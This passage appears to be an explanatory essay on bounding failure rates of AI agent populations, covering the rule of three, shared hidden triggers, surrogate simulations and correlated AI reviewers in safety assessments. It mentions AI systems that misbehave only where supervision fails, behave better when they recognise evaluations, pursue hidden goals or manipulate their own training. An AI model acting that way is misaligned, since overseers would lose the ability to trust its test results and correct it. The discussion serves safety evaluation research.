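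The researchers tested the idea in conversations. They told some models to put human welfare first, some to put the environment first and others to hold no particular values. They then asked ethically provocative questions, such as how to protect nature even if that meant radical changes to civilisation. A person or another AI model tried to push the group towards extreme answers.

King's College London reports that commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions but also hard to correct once they had gone wrong. Open models expressed a wider range of views and were easier to influence. The researchers see this as a source of resilience. But a model that a well-meaning agent can easily correct may be just as easy for a harmful agent to corrupt. A wider range of opinions in a conversation also doesn't show that harmful actions would become rarer.

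Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues state that the probability of all agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. This assumes that the agents are independent and have unrelated goals. If all the agents share a flaw, it sets a minimum probability that adding agents can't lower, as with the co-failure rate. Prompts that assign different values to copies of one model would not remove such a flaw.

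Even when agents are fully independent, having more of them increases the chance that at least one becomes harmful. If five independent agents each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Variety is therefore useful when the other agents can stop a harmful one, but dangerous when one agent can do serious damage before the others react. Competition could also make each agent worse. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues warn that agents competing to solve a problem efficiently, without ethical constraints, may propose more extreme solutions.

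## Testing whole populations and stating a bound

The most direct way to find out how often a population of agents fails is to run the whole population, whether its agents are varied or identical. A run is one trial of every agent, with their shared tools and channels, for a fixed period such as a day. The tester decides beforehand what counts as a failed run, for example at least 100 of 1,000 agents failing, and each run then gives one result.

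Counting agents instead of runs can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The first section described 1,000 agents that all fail on the same 5% of days. A one-day test finds no failures 95% of the time. After such a result, a tester who treats the agents as 1,000 independent observations would conclude, with 95% confidence, that each fails less than 0.3% of the time. But the test observed the shared factor only once, so at the same confidence it rules out only daily failure rates above 95%.

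Such tests seem to be rare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a system safety assessment should cover risks from interacting AI systems and people, and reports that audits of whole systems are not common.

### The rule of three

Let r be the probability that a run fails. If n runs are independent, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r that makes this probability 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which applies the calculation to small medical trials, solves for the limit:

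r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is about −r. The limit is therefore close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial has found no case of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

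The derivation doesn't depend on how the agents inside a run behave. They may copy one another, share a bias or coordinate, which affects r, but 300 clean runs still give a limit of 1%.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. For 99% confidence, the limit after n clean runs is about 4.6/n, so a limit of 1% takes about 460 clean runs.

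If x of the n runs fail, the exact binomial limit is the value of r that solves

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The left side is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer.

| Failed runs out of 300 | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

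A developer who wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1% and still allow for one failure during testing should plan about 473 runs from the start, or about 628 to allow for two. If the developer fixes the agents after a failure, the earlier clean runs no longer count, because they tested a different system. Testing many versions and reporting only one with a clean record is also misleading. If a developer tests 20 versions with 300 runs each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one version gets a clean record is about 63%.

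This method is too expensive for bounding the risk of rare disasters. Showing that a population fails on fewer than one day in a million takes about three million day-long runs without a failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of one of their AI research agents at roughly $4 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. At that price, a day-long run of 1,000 agents would cost $96,000, 300 runs about $29 million, and three million runs about $288 billion.

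### What the limit assumes

A run counts as clean only if the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials that recorded no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of agent populations. If monitoring catches only half of all failed runs, the limit doubles to 6/n. Test length also matters because some failures build up slowly. OpenAI's isolated agents took about five days to go from one request for help to a message board with about 1,200 participants, so hour-long tests would have missed most of that growth.

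The runs must also resemble deployment in every respect that affects the failure rate:

- **Model version.** An update can change how agents respond to one another, so it requires new runs.
- **Group size.** Some populations change their behaviour beyond a critical size, so tests with 50 agents may not apply to 5,000.
- **Inputs and instructions.** Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warn that models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour accordingly. If agents behave better in tests, the limit applies only to tests.
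- **Environment.** Agents that share a website, a code store or a market in deployment need a realistic version of it in the test.

The assumption that the runs are independent is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a developer starts all 300 runs from one copy of a company's code, and 5% of such copies contain a hidden trigger that makes the whole population fail. The chance that all 300 runs are clean is 95%, the same as for a single run. After 300 clean runs, the developer would report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, although the true rate across copies is 5%. Fresh random choices by the agents in each run don't help, because every run has the same code.

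This error always makes a clean record seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is. Let S now stand for whatever the runs have in common, and r(S) for the failure rate given S. The probability of n clean runs is the average of (1 − r(S))ⁿ, which is at least (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the average rate. A shared factor therefore makes a clean record more likely than the rule of three assumes.

Spreading the runs over separate environments makes them more informative. If a trigger makes every run in an affected environment fail, the sample size for that trigger is the number of environments. Three hundred clean runs then give a limit of 26% if they come from 10 environments, 9.5% if they come from 30, and 1% if each run has its own. The environments must still be a fair sample of those in deployment. More runs won't reveal a trigger that is absent from every test environment, such as a date that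 hasn't arrived yet.

A complete statement of the bound might read: "With 95% confidence, 1,000 agents on this model version, with these instructions and tools, have 100 or more failures on at most 1% of days like those sampled." Without the words "like those sampled", the statement would also cover conditions nobody has tested.

### Cheaper substitutes for full runs

If the developer knows about a dangerous condition, it can save runs by creating that condition on purpose. Suppose a payment service that all the agents use goes down on at most 1% of days. If 300 runs with the service switched off produce no failures, the population fails on at most 1% of such days. The chance that an outage and a failure happen on the same day is then at most one in 10,000. Establishing that limit would take about 30,000 ordinary runs. The saving applies only to the known condition, and the 1% estimate of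 how often it occurs must be reliable.

*Probabilistic Methods* is a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute for finding more general ways to estimate the probability of behaviour that is too rare to find by random sampling. One reason to estimate it is that an AI system trying to evade human control might misbehave only in the few cases where supervision is sure to fail. The agenda covers a single model whose possible inputs have an exact mathematical description. Such a description is harder to write for a population, because each agent's inputs depend partly on what the others do.

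Another option is a surrogate simulation, which replaces each agent with a simple formula fitted to its decisions. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin did this for EconAgent, a simulated economy in which every household is a language model that decides each month whether to work and how much to spend. The method has four main steps:

1. Work out what each agent observes, because this determines whether one average can describe the population.
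2. Check that agents with no real behaviour, such as households that toss a coin, don't already reproduce the result of interest.
3. Ask the language model for decisions in a range of situations and fit a formula to them.
4. Put the formula in place of the language model and simulate a population of any size.

The check in step 2 ruled out one of EconAgent's best-known results, the link between unemployment and output. When households worked at random, the correlation between the two was −0.998, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working.

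For EconAgent, the surrogate was a fitted formula with only twelve parameters, six for the decision to work and six for spending. Collecting 3,000 decisions from the model DeepSeek cost $0.44. The correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.62 in the original simulation and −0.67 in the surrogate when DeepSeek reasoned before deciding. It was −0.43 with a plainly worded prompt that asked for no reasoning, and related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. A surrogate therefore represents one model with one prompt, and it needs refitting even when only the way the agent reasons changes.

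As the section on influence explained, a single average works well when every agent responds to the same population-wide figure. If agents respond to their own community or their neighbours, the surrogate has to include that structure. If each agent misreads the figure in its own way, the misreadings can add a bias that doesn't shrink as the population grows. Let v be the variance that misreading adds to one agent's response, and let m be the bias it adds to the average response. The noise in the population average is √(v/N), while the bias stays at m. The two are equal when

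N* = v/m².

Beyond that size, bias outweighs sampling noise. This formula gives the sizes mentioned earlier, about 29 agents for decisions about working and 25,000 for decisions about spending.

The developer can calculate N* from the fitted formula before simulating anything, but the result is only a rough guide. For the same DeepSeek data, the formula gave 29, while simulation results gave about 140. Across 13 sets of answers from five companies' models, N* ranged from about 140 to about 100,000.

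Surrogates are weakest on the rare events that matter most for safety. Suppose an agent responds dangerously to one situation in 10,000. If a surrogate is fitted to 3,000 random situations, there is a 74% chance that none of them triggers the dangerous response, yet a population that makes 10,000 decisions a day would produce it on about 63% of days. Millions of surrogate runs without a failure would bound the failure rate of the surrogates, not that of the agents.

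Extreme events can also depend more on the environment than on the agents. Itkin fitted surrogate traders to the decisions of language models in a stock market simulation called TwinMarket. The surrogates followed trends and copied their peers, as the language models did, but their market lacked the occasional extreme price movements of the original simulation. These appeared only when Itkin increased how strongly trades moved prices, which cannot be learned by questioning the agents. Surrogates may therefore be more useful for choosing which conditions to test in a full run than for replacing that run.

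### Adding up evidence from AI researchers

Population tests are usually one part of a wider safety argument, which may also include experiments, expert reviews and tests of single agents. AI agents increasingly produce and check this evidence. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50. That is at most one in a million of all records of agent activity, flagged or not. People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

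Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this kind of research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Reviewers could miss mistakes in individual papers. People or agents could also make mistakes when combining papers, even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

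They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. The evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but all ten may rely on one theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in 10 million. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and its being false would invalidate all ten, that chance is at least 5%. The shared assumption plays the same role as the shared factor in the theory of voting, with papers in place of agents.

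Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation: training and data shared by the agents, biases shared by human reviewers, and methods and assumptions reused across the research. Some of the dependence may not appear in any pair of papers, as with the three voters in the section on guarantees without independence. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not fails at once.

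Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with AI. Copies of one model have more in common than human researchers do, and they can produce far more papers, which makes hidden connections harder to trace. Training on human approval also tends to leave in place mistakes that people don't notice. Selecting a few key papers would simplify the sum, but the assessment would then depend on the judgment of whoever selected them.

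### Five reviews that agree

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. Five AI reviewers examine it and all approve. Each reviewer gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or not. How much the approvals should reassure the developer depends on how much more likely five approvals are for a safe model than for an unsafe one.

If the reviewers are independent, all five approve a safe model 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of the time and an unsafe one 0.2⁵ = 0.03% of the time. Five approvals are therefore 1,024 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and they lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 0.01%.

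Now suppose the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where five judges were equivalent to about 1.96 independent ones. The correlation alone doesn't determine how often all five approve, so the table uses two models from earlier sections. In one, a shared factor with a beta distribution sets the reviewers' accuracy on each case. In the other, the reviewers make a single shared decision 39% of the time and decide independently otherwise.

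| How the developer counts the reviews | All approve a safe model | All approve an unsafe model | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 80% | 20% | 2.7% |
| Five, independent | 32.8% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Five, correlated (beta) | 56.3% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Five, correlated (all-or-nothing) | 51.2% | 7.8% | 1.7% |

Treating the reviews as independent understates the remaining risk by a factor of about 70 in the beta model and 150 in the all-or-nothing model. In the all-or-nothing model, ten unanimous approvals would be weaker evidence than five, because agreement among all ten suggests that they are behaving like a single reviewer.

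Measurements from real panels show a similar gap. If the nine judges had erred independently, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time, rather than the 90.9% reported earlier, although the figures may differ for safety reviews. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a reviewer from a new family added more than a new prompt did. The panel still outperformed each of its members, which shows that correlated reviews can be useful as long as nobody counts them as independent votes.

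### Replies to the argument

One response is to give research agents problems with a clear test of success. Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. They scored the methods on public benchmarks instead of using human reviewers. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

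This is good evidence that agents can fix faults that benchmarks measure well. It doesn't show how to combine evidence about faults that are hard to measure, and Chen and colleagues chose their tasks partly to avoid that difficulty. They also point out that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is, because the highest score partly reflects luck. A behavioural audit that played no part in choosing the methods reduces this concern. The five agents working on each fault shared a forum and a leaderboard, so if all five arrived at similar methods, those would not be five independent confirmations.

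Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* that much empirical safety research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science owes much of this record to later experiments that expose mistakes. If a dangerous AI model is wrongly judged safe, the evidence of the mistake might be the harm the model causes. Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest for results that other researchers can safely test, and weaker for the final judgment that a model is safe to release.

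People may also trust AI-written research less because they know some of it is wrong. This caution helps, but a fixed discount on each paper or review doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer in the example treats each approval as only twice as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, instead of four times. Five approvals then multiply the odds that the model is safe by 32, while the beta model gives a factor of 15. Twenty approvals multiply the odds by over a million, while the beta model gives a factor of about 53. The discount has to grow with the number of reviews, and setting it requires an estimate of what the reviews have in common.

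Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping these connections with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on the others. They also propose testing AI agents on groups of related events with known outcomes. An agent that counts the same evidence twice would make overconfident forecasts, and researchers could measure the overconfidence before relying on the agent to assess a new model.
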